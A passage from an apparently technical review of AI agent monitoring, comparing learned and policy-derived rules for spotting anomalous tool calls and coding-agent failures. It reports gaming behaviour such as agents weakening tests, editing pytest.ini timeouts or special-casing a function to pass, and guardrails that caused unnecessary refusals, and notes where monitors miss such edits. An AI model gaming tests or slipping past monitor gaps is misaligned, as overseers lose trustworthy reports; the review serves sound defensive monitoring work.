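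The effect on detection was much smaller. Adding the generated logs to the training data raised the F1 of three neural detectors on HDFS by 3.7, 1.5 and 0.2 points. One likely reason is that the public HDFS data contains so few event types that learning thousands of others helps little there. The labels are also narrow. AnomalyGen marks a sequence as anomalous when it contains error codes or words such as "Exception", "fail" or "cannot", and Li and colleagues acknowledge that these criteria may miss new kinds of anomaly. An agent's source code determines which tool calls are possible, but not which ones the model will make or whether the user has allowed them.

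*LLM as an Algorithmist* (Ye, Li and colleagues, 2025) describes LLM-DAS, a method that targets the weaknesses of a particular detector. Gemini 2.5 Pro receives a description of how the detector works, but none of the data, and writes a program to generate anomalies that should be hard for the detector to recognise. The program typically alters normal records that the detector already scores as slightly suspicious, without making them much easier to detect. A second classifier learns to separate these artificial anomalies from normal records, and LLM-DAS adds the classifier's score to the original detector's.

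Ye and colleagues tested this with five detectors on 36 datasets of tabular records, not logs. AUC-PR, which summarises precision across all levels of recall on a scale from 0 to 1, rose by an average of 0.04 to 0.07, depending on the detector, with gains on 25 to 30 of the datasets. The artificial anomalies have to suit the detector. In a smaller test on seven datasets, a program written for one detector lowered another detector's AUC-PR by an average of 0.02, and by 0.19 on the worst dataset. A program written for the detector being tested raised the average by 0.03 but lowered the score on two of the seven datasets.

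This approach may suit readable rules even better, because the model can inspect the rule. It could notice that `test_changed_after_failure` misses `sed` edits and generate runs that contain them. If the policy forbids those edits, every such run is a new counterexample for the repair step. However, a model that overlooked `pytest.ini` when writing the rule may overlook it again when trying to break it, so it would make sense to use a different model to look for failures.

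## Experiments with rules learned from agent runs

Most of the readable rules that researchers have learned from agent runs either need a language model to apply them or are given to the agent as instructions. A few run as code, and these come closest to the loop that CodeAD uses on system logs.

### Rules learned from normal runs

*TraceAegis* (Liu, Ruan and colleagues, 2025) learns rules only from normal runs, so it defines an anomaly as a departure from earlier behaviour. It reads the tool calls, arguments and results that pass through a gateway between the agent and its tools, and does not need the agent's prompts or reasoning.

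One of their test agents directs patients to hospital departments. It looks up symptom keywords, asks a tool which departments suit them, and fetches a checklist from each department. TraceAegis turns such runs into rules in four steps:

1. A program gives each tool a level. It starts with the earliest position at which the tool appears in any run, then reduces some of these numbers until they agree across all the runs. If one run visits orthopaedics before psychiatry and another does the reverse, the two checklist tools end up on the same level.
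2. The program splits each run into execution units that follow the levels. A run that visits both departments becomes two units, one ending in orthopaedics and one in psychiatry.
3. A language model reads each unit and writes a rule for it, such as "knee pain leads to orthopaedics".
4. The model merges rules that share a tool sequence, for example into "knee pain or arm pain leads to orthopaedics".

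TraceAegis splits a new run in the same way. Ordinary code can detect a unit whose tool sequence appeared in no normal run and raise an alert. If every sequence is familiar, a language model compares the conditions in each unit with the rule for its sequence. A run that sends a patient with foot pain to an ear, nose and throat specialist should fail this second check. TraceAegis therefore needs a language model to write the rules, merge them, and judge every new run that passes the first check.

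The model's prompts could lead to both missed errors and false alarms. Two sets of conditions match if they share at least one similar item, even if other items are extra or missing. An orthopaedic referral alone for a patient with knee pain and chest pain would probably pass, because knee pain matches. When merging rules, the model keeps conditions that appear in most instances and drops outliers, so a rare but legitimate symptom could later cause a false alarm.

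Liu, Ruan and colleagues tested TraceAegis on the clinic agent and on an agent that handles purchase requests for a car manufacturer. They generated 1,300 normal and 300 anomalous runs for each agent. Half of the anomalies had unfamiliar tool sequences, caused by malicious or out-of-scope requests and tool responses. The other half had familiar sequences with the wrong content, such as a patient with back pain being sent to psychiatry. The table compares F1 scores, as percentages, for three of the five language models they tried, when judging the runs alone and when working within TraceAegis.

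| Language model | Clinic, alone | Clinic, TraceAegis | Purchasing, alone | Purchasing, TraceAegis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | 85.0 | 96.5 | 84.2 | 93.2 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 86.5 | 94.8 | 64.8 | 93.6 |
| Gemma-3-27B | 66.6 | 81.4 | 51.2 | 73.9 |

F1 rose for all five models on both agents. On the purchasing agent, TraceAegis caught all 150 anomalies with unfamiliar sequences, whichever model it used. Of the 150 with familiar sequences, it caught 130 with DeepSeek-V3 but only 64 with Gemma. The check that runs as code gave the same result each time, and the variation came from the check that relies on a language model.

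The published precision, recall and accuracy are consistent with a test set of 300 normal and 300 anomalous runs per agent. Assuming that test set, TraceAegis raised false alarms on about 10 of the 300 normal clinic runs (3.3%) with DeepSeek-V3 and about 108 (36%) with Gemma. Severe monitor evasion appeared in roughly 2% of real coding sessions. If 2% of runs were anomalous, about 37% of alerts would be correct at the 3.3% false alarm rate.

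The baselines did not include a simple detector. Normal clinic runs averaged 4.67 tool calls, while the two kinds of anomalous runs averaged 3.41 and 6.63, so a program that only counts calls might have caught many of the anomalies. Simple counts work well on several system-log datasets.

Badly constructed rules can be worse than none. With GPT-OSS-120B, removing the hierarchy of levels lowered F1 from 94.8 to 49.9, while the model reached 86.5 without any rules. In one example, the rule produced without the hierarchy mixed visits to three departments and left out part of the oncology visit.

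TraceAegis was also used in a security exercise at a technology company, where testers attacked an agent that looks for software vulnerabilities. It caught 132 of 140 crafted anomalies, including a run in which the agent wrote its report before checking its findings. This is a recall of 94.3%, which Liu, Ruan and colleagues call accuracy. They don't report the number of false alarms in the exercise.

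The method suits agents that use their tools in a fairly fixed order, but a coding agent may begin with `run_command` in one run and `edit_file` in another. TraceAegis would then put both tools at the top level, and every unit would contain only one call. In the invented run about `parse_price`, it would not capture that the agent edited the test after the test failed.

### Instructions learned from failed runs

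*AGENTGUARD* (Dai and Wang, 2026) learns rules from failures instead. It uses 642 documented failures of coding agents on 382 tasks. In each failure, reviewers had identified one anomalous action, meaning something an agent should not do, such as exceeding the scope of the task, weakening a test or claiming success without evidence. Dai and Wang set aside 100 tasks for testing and built rules from 461 failures on the other 282.

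AgentGuard turns each failure into a finding, which records the context, the action, its outcome, the supporting evidence and the stage of the work. It then turns each finding into a rule with five fields. Dai and Wang's example is almost the same as the invented run about `parse_price`.

| Field | Rule for this case |
|---|---|
| When | The task needs a fix in the source code, and a test exposes the bug |
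| DoNot | Change the assertion to get past the failure |
| Unless | The task explicitly asks for a correction to the test |
| Instead | Fix the source code and run the test again |
| ApplyAt | While changing the project and validating the change |

The Unless field excludes the case of the shop that stopped charging cents, and a language model can judge from the instruction whether the exclusion applies. But nobody can execute the five-field rule on a log to find which runs it flags.

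AgentGuard next reduces the 461 candidate rules to 15 guardrails. It merges duplicates and absorbs a specific rule into a general one if the general rule restricts no additional legitimate behaviour. If two rules prescribe different responses to the same action, it keeps them separate or narrows when they apply. It repeats these steps until the set stops changing. Each remaining rule keeps a link to its evidence. The guardrails fall into five groups, and the agent loads only those relevant to the current instruction.

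This process compares rules with each other but never runs a rule on a log and returns a counterexample. The source data also contains no normal runs, which could have exposed overly broad rules.

Claude Code, running Claude Haiku 4.5, attempted each of the 100 held-out tasks three times with the guardrails and three times without them, for a total of 600 runs. Every task combined legitimate work with one injected step, such as an unsafe request or a command that doesn't exist, meant to provoke a failure. Three reviewers judged all the runs.

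| Outcome | Without guardrails | With guardrails |
|---|---|---|
| Abnormal behaviour | 69.0% | 26.7% |
| Injected step handled correctly | 25.0% | 62.7% |
| All feasible legitimate work completed | 49.0% | 42.0% |
| Unnecessary refusal | 0% | 19.3% |
| Fully successful run | 21.7% | 35.0% |

The reduction in abnormal behaviour is large, with a 95% confidence interval of 33.0 to 51.7 percentage points. The drop in completed legitimate work could be due to chance, but the increase in refusals could not. With the guardrails, the agent unnecessarily refused or abandoned legitimate work in 58 of 300 runs. The lack of normal runs in the source data may partly explain this.

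Abnormal behaviour disappeared from 41 tasks, remained in 33 and appeared in 3 where it had been absent. Dai and Wang don't report how many of the 33 tasks lacked a suitable guardrail, how many had one that the agent failed to load, and how many had one that the agent loaded but ignored. Each problem would need a different remedy.

The experiment measures whether rules improve an agent's behaviour, not whether they detect failures. The guardrails only add text to the agent's prompt. Nothing executes them, blocks a tool call or raises an alert, so the study has no recall or false-positive rate for them. Dai and Wang also didn't compare them with a short generic warning, so it is unclear how much the learned content contributed.

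All 600 runs used one code repository and one model, which newer models have since surpassed. Because of the injected steps, the 69% baseline failure rate is much higher than normal. The test tasks also contained the same broad kinds of trap as the tasks used to learn the rules. Reviewers could see the guardrail text in the logs, so their expectations may have influenced their judgements. Their close agreement doesn't rule out this bias, because they may have shared the same expectations.

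*RIMRULE* (2026) also distils readable rules from failed runs and gives them to the agent. It pairs each failed run with a correct run of the same task, which provides some of the contrast that AgentGuard lacks. It then prunes the rules to a compact set.

In *Self-Improving AI Coding Agents Through Accumulated Behavioral Rules*, Aggarwal and Ghalaty (2026) collect rules from people instead. When engineers accept a review comment about a mistake that could recur, they add a rule to a file that agents load at the start of each session. On a platform with more than 35 services, the file grew from 5 to 18 behavioural rules in four weeks. Nine kinds of error that the rules addressed did not recur in 74 session-exposures.

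Each exposure pairs one kind of error with one later session. The 74 exposures come from only 11 sessions, four of which were mainly for writing code, so in many exposures the agent may have had no chance to repeat the error. The study had no control group, and Aggarwal and Ghalaty present the result as an observation rather than proof that the rules worked.

They also describe an early rule that required agents to dispose of every disposable resource. A later rule prohibited disposing of network clients that came from a particular factory. A code review exposed the conflict, and the team narrowed the first rule, in effect adding an exclusion for the counterexample the reviewer had found.

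Another rule shows why human approval is not enough. It replaces the condition `!A || !B || !C` with `!A && !B && !C`, on the grounds that the first is always true. But the first is false when A, B and C are all true, so the stated reason is correct only if they can't all be true at once, as when code compares one variable with three different values. A program that tried all eight combinations of truth values would have found the mistake.

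### Detectors that run as code

Min, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *TraceDance*, combine executable detectors, a repair loop and agent logs, although they use the detectors to build benchmarks rather than to monitor agents. A developer describes an unwanted behaviour, and the system looks for examples of it in recorded sessions:

1. GPT-5.6-Sol writes an anchor, a piece of code that searches for the behaviour, and a criterion for confirming what the anchor finds.
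2. A program and a second language model check that the code is safe to run.
3. The anchor searches the logs, and a cheaper model checks a sample of the results against the criterion.
4. If the cheaper model confirms few of them, the anchor is probably too broad. If the anchor finds very little, it is probably too narrow. GPT-5.6-Sol receives these statistics with some examples and revises the anchor.

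Min and colleagues had 252,557 sessions from two agent systems and tested nine requests for behaviours that were not in their catalogue. Three requests produced a benchmark from the first version of the detector, five more did after the detector was revised, and one never did. This is direct evidence that revision helps on agent logs, but it covers only nine cases, and success meant finding at least five valid examples rather than reaching a certain accuracy. Two human annotators checked a sample of examples from all the benchmarks, and both confirmed the behaviour in 84% of them. That figure is for the anchors and the cheaper model together, so the anchors alone are probably less precise.

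The cheaper model reads only what the anchor returns, so the feedback can include false alarms as counterexamples but not missed cases. An anchor that overlooks `sed` edits could therefore still pass. With the same token budget, TraceDance found more confirmed cases than a keyword search or a language model reading sessions directly, but this comparison doesn't show how many cases all three missed.

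*SWE-Trail* (Li, Yu and colleagues, 2026) learns detectors from earlier attempts at the same coding task. One detector recognises an agent that has edited a file and keeps reading without running any tests. The system replays each detector on the recorded attempts and discards those without enough support. CodeAD's filter is similar but uses separate validation windows.

When generating training data, SWE-Trail uses these detectors to decide when an agent should try an alternative action. Models trained on this data scored 2.33 points higher on one benchmark and 1.60 higher on another than models trained on independent attempts. With randomly chosen moments, the gains fell to 0.89 and 0.32 points. The detectors seem to find useful moments, but the experiment doesn't measure their error rates.

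*Learn then Bet* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) measures error rates for rules that a search program learns without a language model. The program starts with a list of yes-or-no facts about each step, such as whether a tool call failed or whether the agent repeated an earlier action. Each rule combines one or more of these facts and matches a step when all of them are true. The monitor fires on a step if any rule matches. The program edits the rules to widen the gap between how often the monitor fires in runs that need intervention and in runs that don't.

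One match is not enough to stop a run. The monitor keeps a running total of evidence, which starts at 1, and at each step it multiplies the total by

e^(λX) / (1 − p₀ + p₀e^λ)

where X is 1 if the monitor fires and 0 if it doesn't, p₀ is a reference firing rate, and λ determines how much each match counts. If p₀ is 0.1 and e^λ is 4, a match multiplies the evidence by 3.08 and a step without a match multiplies it by 0.77. With a threshold of 20, two matches in a row would leave the total at 9.5, and a third would raise it to 29 and trigger an intervention. The total carries over from step to step, so it can combine weak signs that would fall into different log windows.

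Chen and colleagues tested the monitor on coding tasks with Ministral 3 8B, a small open-weight model. It stopped 13.64% of the runs that would have succeeded (its false-positive rate). Among the runs it did not stop, the success rate was 21.59%, compared with 18.33% without the monitor. These figures imply that it caught only about 30% of failing runs. They are consistent with a test set of 120 runs, where 22 would have succeeded and the monitor stopped 3 of those 22. With so few successful runs, the actual false-positive rate could be anywhere from about 3% to 35%. Many of the failing runs, like those that LivePlan missed, may leave no distinctive pattern of tool calls.

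Narrower checks can have much lower false-positive rates. In *Real-Time Detection and Repair of LLM Agent Failures* (2026), deterministic checks raised no false alarms on 63 healthy episodes, while a monitor that looks for unusual behaviour raised 11 on the same episodes. One of the checks, which tests whether tool calls follow the tool's contract, raised no false alarms on 1,825 healthy episodes. If those episodes were independent, its false-positive rate is below about 0.16%. It caught 46% of the episodes with corrupted context and 44% of those with loops, but no episodes with other kinds of injected failure.

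Differences in log format can limit such checks. *What Resolve Rate Hides* (2026) describes TraceProbe, a catalogue of fixed detection rules. TraceProbe first converts each coding agent's log to a shared action format, so the same rule can run on logs from different agents.

### Locating the faulty step and explaining an alert

A trained detector can indicate where a run went wrong without using readable rules. In *TrajAD*, Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned Qwen3-4B, a language model with 4 billion parameters, to judge whether a run is anomalous and name the first faulty step. To get enough labelled errors, they took correct runs, inserted an error at a known step, and had a language model continue each run from there. The dataset has 63,484 runs, half of them normal. The errors include wrong actions, redundant steps and failures to stop when a task is finished or impossible.

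TrajAD reached an F1 of 81.8%, compared with 70.4% for the same model without the training. It identified the exact step and gave a similar enough description of the error in 53.8% of cases, while none of the untrained models exceeded 9.1%. Those models had at most 8 billion parameters, so the comparison doesn't show how well today's largest models would do.

Locating errors was harder on an unfamiliar kind of task. When the researchers excluded all tasks set in simulated physical environments from training, F1 on those tasks fell only slightly, from 83.8% to 83.1%, but exact localisation fell from 52.5% to 38.3%.

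The artificial errors may also make the test easier. In an anomalous run, the text after the inserted error comes from a different model than the text before it, so TrajAD could partly be detecting the change of model. A fair control would have the second model rewrite the ends of normal runs without adding an error.

*PrefixGuard* (Huang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) falls between a trained detector and readable rules. It trains a neural network to warn of failure during a run, then builds a small state machine from the event labels the network learns. With the threshold set for a 10% false-alarm rate, the network caught between 56.1% and 93.0% of failing runs, depending on the benchmark. The state machines averaged between 5 and 32 states and kept about 91% of the network's score for ranking risky runs. A person can replay a run and see when it entered a high-risk state, but the event labels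 have no predefined meaning, so the person has to work out from the log what each one represents.

These systems differ in what they provide with an alert and in how much of it a person can verify.

| System | What an alert can point to | What a person can check without a neural network |
|---|---|---|
| CodeAD | The rule that fired | The whole verdict |
| Learn then Bet | The matching rules and the evidence total | The whole verdict |
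| TraceAegis, unfamiliar sequence | The new tool sequence | The whole verdict, given the normal runs |
| TraceAegis, familiar sequence | The rule and the model's reason for a mismatch | The rule, but not how the model applied it |
| PrefixGuard | The path through the state machine | The path, once the network has labelled the events |
| TrajAD | The faulty step and a description of the error | Only whether the log supports the description |

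AgentGuard is not in the table because it raises no alerts. TrajAD's output may be the most useful for undoing an error, since it identifies a step to return to. But when TrajAD finds nothing wrong, it leaves no condition that an auditor could inspect to see what it missed.

### Which system-log results hold for agents

Several results from the system-log experiments would matter for an agent monitor, but researchers have so far reproduced only some of them on agent runs.

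| Result on system logs | Evidence from agent runs |
|---|---|
| A language model can write working detection code | Reproduced in TraceDance, starting from descriptions of behaviour instead of labelled windows |
| Repair makes more rules usable | Supported by nine requests in TraceDance, without a measure of missed cases |
| Rules that run as code can have very few false alarms | Reproduced for fixed checks, but not for rules learned from runs |
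| Learned rules can reach an F1 of about 90% | Reproduced in TraceAegis, but only with a language model applying some of the rules and on agents with fixed workflows |
| Contrasting normal and anomalous windows improves the rules | Not tested for executable rules |

Rules about tool order may work for more than one model. *Automata from Agent Traces* (2026) reports that a single state machine fitted the runs of four chat models on a customer-service benchmark. The tools, tasks and prompts appeared to shape the order of actions more than the model did. However, a state machine that fits every run may also fit runs that contain violations.

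The AgentGuard experiment could supply data for a direct test of CodeAD's method. Its reviewers judged 600 runs, and in 41 tasks they found abnormal behaviour only in runs without the guardrails. Each of those tasks therefore has both normal and abnormal runs, which contrastive sampling requires. Anyone using these runs would have to remove the guardrail text first, or the model could write a rule that only checks whether that text is present.

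## Experiments with rules derived from written policies

A team that has no labelled violations can start from a written policy, such as a customer-service agent's instructions about refunds and identity checks or a coding agent's file of project rules. A person or a language model turns each sentence of the policy into a condition that a program can test on a log. In this section, an anomaly is an action that the policy does not permit, even if the action is common. Most of the systems below check a tool call just before it runs and can block it. The same check works on a finished log, and several of the studies replay recorded runs.

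### Rules about the order of events

Many policy sentences concern order, such as "confirm with the user before deleting a record". Three patterns cover a large share of them:

- A must precede B: whenever B occurs at position i, A occurred at some position j < i.
- A must be followed by B: whenever A occurs at position i, B occurs at some position j > i.
- A never occurs: no position in the run contains A.

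Linear temporal logic, which adds time operators to ordinary logic, expresses these patterns as always(B → once A), always(A → eventually B) and always(not A). The patterns predate AI agents. *AgentLTL* (Elkoussy and Perez, 2026) bases its rule language on DECLARE, which dates from 2007 and is used to check business process logs.

Kekatos, Lekidis and colleagues (2026), in *Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents*, describe a recorded run with four calls: `search_db`, `read`, `confirm_for_deletion` and `delete`. Suppose the last two calls both concern record 17, and the policy requires a confirmation for each record. This rule returns the first entry that breaks the requirement:

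```python
def deleted_without_confirmation(run):
    confirmed = set()
    for e in run:
        if e.get("tool") == "confirm_for_deletion":
            confirmed.add(e["record"])
        elif e.get("tool") == "delete" and e["record"] not in confirmed:
            return e["entry"]
    return None
```

The set stays empty through entries 1 and 2. Entry 3 adds record 17. At entry 4 the agent deletes record 17, which is in the set, so the run passes. If the agent had confirmed record 17 but deleted record 71, the rule would have returned entry 4.

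The example also includes two invented rules, which require the agent to notify the user after a deletion and never to disable backups. The table shows the state of all three rules as the run proceeds.

| After | Confirm before deleting | Notify after deleting | Never disable backups |
|---|---|---|---|
| `search_db` | holds | holds | holds |
| `read` | holds | holds | holds |
| `confirm_for_deletion` | holds | holds | holds |
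| `delete` | holds | pending | holds |
| end of run | satisfied | violated | satisfied |

A monitor can report a missing confirmation or a disabled backup as soon as it happens, because nothing later in the run can undo it. But a duty to notify stays pending until the run ends, because the agent could still fulfil it at the next step, as Xiao, Liu and Nuzzo explain in *Symbolic Temporal Supervision of LLM Agents Using Contracts* (2026).

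The code above reads the run from the start and stores only the confirmed records. It can therefore match a deletion to a confirmation hundreds of entries earlier, which a rule limited to a single log window can't do.

### Rules extracted from prompts

In *Willful Disobedience*, Sharma, Barke and Zorn (2026) use a language model both to find the rules and to check them. Their system, AgentPex, reads an agent's instructions and tool descriptions and lists the explicit rules on what replies may contain, what order steps must follow, which tools may not be called after which others, and what values arguments may take. For one airline run, it listed 68 rules about replies and 36 about order. It also predicts a plan and a final state for each task. GPT-5 mini then checks the run against each list and gives scores from 0 to 100.

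The test used 424 runs from τ²-bench, a benchmark of simulated customer-service conversations about flights, retail orders and telecom problems. A run gets full marks if the final database and the agent's final communication are correct. In 48 (83%) of the 58 Claude 3.5 Sonnet runs with full marks, the agent broke at least one procedural rule.

Most of the violations were of the policy's rule against writing to the customer and calling a tool in the same message. Claude broke this rule 449 times, in 128 of its 140 runs. More serious violations were rarer. In seven instances, o4-mini made changes to an account without verifying the customer's identity.

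Xiao and colleagues checked 4,464 τ²-bench runs with 37 executable rules and no language model. Depending on the domain, Claude 3.7 Sonnet got the right outcome on all four attempts for 25% to 60% of tasks, but it did so without a violation for 0%. When the researchers left out the rule about simultaneous messages, that 0% rose to between 19% and 59%, so nearly the whole gap came from a rule about message format. The policy contains this rule, so a monitor is correct to flag violations of it. But a policy written as a list of instructions rarely ranks them, and a monitor that gives them equal weight would hide the seven skipped identity checks among hundreds of trivial alerts. Sharma and colleagues warn of this problem and suggest severity levels.

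The evidence for AgentPex's accuracy is encouraging but limited. People checked 13 violations it flagged and found all 13 correct, which is compatible with an error rate of up to about 21%. They also compared ten extracted rules with the prompt. Nine matched fully, but the tenth had lost a condition, so, like a rule with a missing exclusion, it would flag cases the policy allows. Some alerts aren't based on the policy. In one airline run, AgentPex marked the agent down for not looking up the reservations again after cancelling them, but that step came from the plan the model had predicted.

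AgentPex takes 139 seconds and costs about 2 cents per run, or $19,000 for a million runs. Xiao and colleagues report that their checker takes 0.16 milliseconds per call on another benchmark. However, its 37 rules cover only what can be checked from tool names, arguments and call order. Xiao and colleagues left out rules that need facts from the company's database, and code of this kind can't determine whether a reply is too subjective.

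*VIGIL* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2026) compiles the documentation of agent skills, which are reusable packages of instructions and tools, into rules of the three patterns. A logic solver then identifies the call that broke a rule. VIGIL reached 95.8% recall and 89.6% precision on 152 labelled runs and found 34 confirmed violations in 216 runs of published skills. AgentLTL adds a rule that every file path, identifier and number in an agent's final answer must appear in the output of some tool, and it uses the same rules as a reward for training agents.

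### Policies as generated code

Miculicich, Parmar and colleagues (2025), in *VeriGuard*, have a language model write the policy as a Python function, along with constraints that the function must satisfy. The draft then goes through three stages:

1. Validation: the model looks for ambiguities in the request and asks the user about them. If no user is available, it chooses the most plausible reading.
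2. Testing: the model writes test cases and revises the function until it passes them all or reaches a limit on attempts.
3. Verification: Nagini, a program verifier for Python, tries to prove that whenever the preconditions hold before the function runs, the postconditions hold afterwards. If the proof fails, the model receives a counterexample or an error trace and tries again.

VeriGuard's verification step makes it a form of counterexample-guided synthesis, but the feedback can change either the function or the constraints. The model could therefore get past a failed proof by weakening the constraint. AutoCedar, by contrast, keeps its floors and ceilings fixed during repair.

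On Agent Security Bench, attacks succeeded in 51.9% of cases against an undefended agent running Gemini 2.5 Flash and in none with VeriGuard. A plain language-model judge with the same input also stopped every attack, but it interfered more with legitimate work. The agent completed 40.2% of its tasks under the judge and 63.3% with VeriGuard. On a test of access to hospital databases, all of VeriGuard's decisions were correct. On a similar test for web agents, it caught 99.0% of the forbidden actions with GPT-4o, and 91.3% of its denials were correct.

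When the researchers added the stages one at a time, attack success reached zero before they added verification, so these results don't show what the formal proof contributes. The figures for this experiment are also hard to reconcile with the main results. For one type of attack, the success rate is 31.75% after the first layer of defence, but only 15% in the main table with no defence.

VeriGuard also needs a language model for every check, to read the agent's text and fill in the function's arguments, such as the recipients of an email. The proof covers the function but not this step, so an auditor who reruns the check could get a different verdict. Ordinary code could fill in many of the arguments from a log that stores them in separate fields.

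Some rules need facts from outside the log. *Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents* (Kamath, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) presents Agent-C, whose rules can query the state of the tools, for example to check that an order belongs to the customer the agent has identified. Agent-C applies the rules while the model is still generating a tool call, which raised compliance on the older τ-bench from 77.4% to 100% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and from 83.7% to 100% for GPT-5.

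### A monitor with a proof

Sankar, Ganguly and colleagues (2026), in *LEANGUARD*, keep the language model out of the policy check and prove that the checking program is correct. They write policies in Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check mathematical proofs. A permit allows a class of actions, a requirement adds a condition, and a forbid blocks an action outright. The decision combines them:

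allow ⇔ (at least one permit holds) ∧ (every requirement holds) ∧ (no forbid holds) ∧ (no rule runs into an error)

In the retail policy, a permit covers the agent's tools. Among other requirements, the customer must have logged in, own the order and have confirmed the change. If the data for a rule is missing, the rule produces an error and LeanGuard denies the call.

The proof establishes that, for every policy and every possible history, the program's decision agrees with the mathematical definition of the policy.

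Sankar and colleagues wrote 45 rules for the 43 agent tools in τ²-bench and ran five Qwen models on 278 tasks. In the 1,390 runs without a guard, they found at least 33 calls that broke the rules and changed data. LeanGuard blocks such calls by design, so none ran when it was used. Agents completed 72.7% of the tasks without the guard, 68.9% when denials gave no reason, and 70.9% when denials identified the broken rule.

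LeanGuard can also search for a permitted version of a denied call. If an account has spent 60 units of a budget of 100 and the agent tries to spend 70, the search can return a call that spends 40, if the task allows a smaller amount. The search tries a finite list of edits and returns an edited call only with a proof that the policy allows it. Of 1,613 denials in the recorded runs, 252 were caused by argument values, and the search repaired 88 of these, typically in 2 milliseconds. In 64 cases, the repair sent a refund to the original payment method.

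The agents never received these repairs, so their effect on task success is unknown. A repair would still make an alert easier for a log reader to understand, because it shows the nearest compliant call. It could also serve as a normal example for contrastive sampling.

### How the log limits the rules

The 33 forbidden calls are a lower bound, because replaying the unguarded runs doesn't reveal whether the customer had consented. In the guarded runs, a simulated confirmation screen recorded consent, and LeanGuard stopped 338 changes that the customer had not confirmed. A monitor with only the ordinary log could not have found these reliably.

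Kekatos and colleagues ran several monitors and rules on the same recorded runs. They wrote five general rules, each requiring approval before one kind of risky action: deleting something, switching off a protection, moving money, sending data out, or changing a device or its settings. They applied these rules to AgentDojo, a benchmark of attacks on tool-using agents, and to STAC, a set of 483 recorded chains of calls that end in a harmful step.

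The rules flagged 347 chains (71.8%) on STAC. Four monitoring programs, including one with a machine-checked proof of correctness, each flagged the same number. The proof didn't improve detection here because the unproved programs were already applying the rules correctly.

On AgentDojo, the rules flagged 70.1% of the successful attacks on GPT-4o, but also 29.3% of the benign runs. If 2% of runs contained a successful attack, fewer than 5% of the flagged runs would be successful attacks. The rules flag so many benign runs because none of the 6,899 AgentDojo runs contains an approval. The user writes only one message, at the start. The rule "no risky action without approval" therefore becomes "no risky action", and a keyword search would give the same verdicts.

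The rules became more selective when they relied on information the log did record. In AgentDojo's banking tasks, Kekatos and colleagues replaced the rule about approvals with one that flags a transfer only if the payee has not appeared earlier in the account data. They made the same change for emails to unknown contacts in the office tasks.

| Rule | Successful attacks flagged | Benign runs flagged |
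|---|---|---|
| Banking: any transfer without approval | 79.2% | 44.0% |
| Banking: transfer to an unknown payee | 70.0% | 24.0% |
| Office: anything sent out without approval | 42.5% | 15.2% |
| Office: email to an unknown contact | 39.2% | 10.9% |

The percentages for benign runs come from only 25 banking runs and 46 office runs. Across all the models in AgentDojo, the narrower rules removed 75 false alarms from 700 benign banking runs and 37 from 1,376 office runs. They couldn't add any, because each fires only where the broader rule already does. If 2% of runs contained an attack, only about 6% of the alerts would be correct even for the rule about payees.

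Xiao and colleagues did much better on AgentDojo. Their rules reduced the attack success rate across 22 models from 18.0% to 5.3%, stopping about 71% of the attacks that would otherwise have succeeded, with a false-positive rate of only 0.8%. At the same 2% attack rate, about 64% of alerts would be correct. However, the researchers had a large advantage because they took each task's legitimate targets partly from the benchmark's record of what a correct solution changes. A deployed monitor has no such record, although it could ask users to approve a list of targets before a run starts.

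Kekatos and colleagues propose that logs record twelve fields for each event: the time, actor, tool, action, object, recipient, source, approval identifier, session identifier, state before, state after, and how far the source can be trusted. None of the three attack benchmarks they examined has real timestamps, so they tested timed rules on logs they wrote themselves. One such rule accepts an export 12 hours after the user's consent and rejects it after 48 hours. Real agent logs usually have timestamps but less often record approvals and system states.

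Adding a field for approvals is not enough if users have no chance to approve anything. In τ-bench, where the simulated customer keeps talking to the agent, 52.5% of 1,980 runs contain an explicit approval before the agent changes data. In STAC, only 0.6% contain one before the harmful step. The failure of the general rules is therefore stronger evidence about the attack benchmarks than about agent logs in general.

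### Errors outside the proof

Even when a monitor provably follows its rules, there can be errors in the code that extracts facts from the log, the translation of the policy into rules, or the policy itself.

Kekatos and colleagues found that their program had misclassified some tools, although its logical formulas were correct. The program recognised approvals by searching tool names for certain strings, including "ack", which also matched unrelated Slack tools. It also mistook some tools that only read data for approvals or financial actions. Correcting both mistakes raised detection on AgentDojo from 61.6% to 70.1%.

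Translation errors can make a rule too strict or too lenient. Two of LeanGuard's rules are stricter than the policy they came from, and 164 of the calls it blocked on τ²-bench broke only those two. To look for rules that were too lenient, Sankar and colleagues had a language model judge the guarded runs against the original policy text. Among the runs where LeanGuard's denials included reasons, the judge flagged 88, although the Lean policy had allowed every call that ran. Some flags were the judge's mistakes. In 18 cases, LeanGuard had allowed roaming because the customer's line was abroad, and the judge did not take this into account. Other flags concerned requirements missing from the Lean policy, or confirmations that the simulated screen had recorded wrongly.

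Disagreements between the rule and the judge are useful for the test-and-repair loop because each one is a possible counterexample. A person can decide whether the rule, the recorded fact or the judge is wrong. The formal policy does most of the checking, and people have to label only the disputed cases. This procedure can't find errors that the rule and the judge share.

Xiao and colleagues measured how many violations rules translated from a written policy can miss. They used SOPBench, in which each task comes with an explicit operating procedure, and replayed 5,435 recorded runs that violated the procedure. Their rules caught 75.1% of these runs, with a false-positive rate below 1% for 19 of the 23 models that had produced the runs. Giving the monitor perfect information about the most influential fact, whether the final action had succeeded, raised recall only to 75.4%. The researchers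 conclude that the missed violations involve requirements that the rules don't cover.

In a live test with Gemini 2.5 Flash, the same rules gave the right result on 98% of the tasks that the procedure forbids, but they caught only 54.7% of the 95 recorded violations by that model. Testing on recorded runs is closer to how a monitor that reads logs would work.

Rules derived from a policy can miss failures that the policy's writers didn't think to forbid, just as rules learned from labels can miss failures absent from the labelled cases. All 136 STAC chains that the general rules missed ended in an action outside the five risky kinds, such as a change to a calendar or a spam filter.

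### Listing forbidden or permitted actions

A list of permitted actions can catch failures that nobody foresaw, because anything outside the list raises an alert. LeanGuard similarly denies every call that no permit covers. A log monitor that took this approach would use "abnormal" as its default verdict, whereas CodeAD's default is "normal".

In the invented run about `parse_price`, the user's instruction forbids changes to the tests. A stricter policy might permit changes only to `src/prices.py`. The table compares the two, assuming that the log records every file edit.

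| What the agent does | Forbid edits to `tests/` | Permit edits only to `src/prices.py` |
|---|---|---|
| Changes the assertion in the test | alert | alert |
| Raises a timeout in `pytest.ini` | missed | alert |
| Correctly fixes a rounding function in another source file | no alert | false alarm |
| Makes `parse_price` return 12.5 only when the test calls it | missed | missed |

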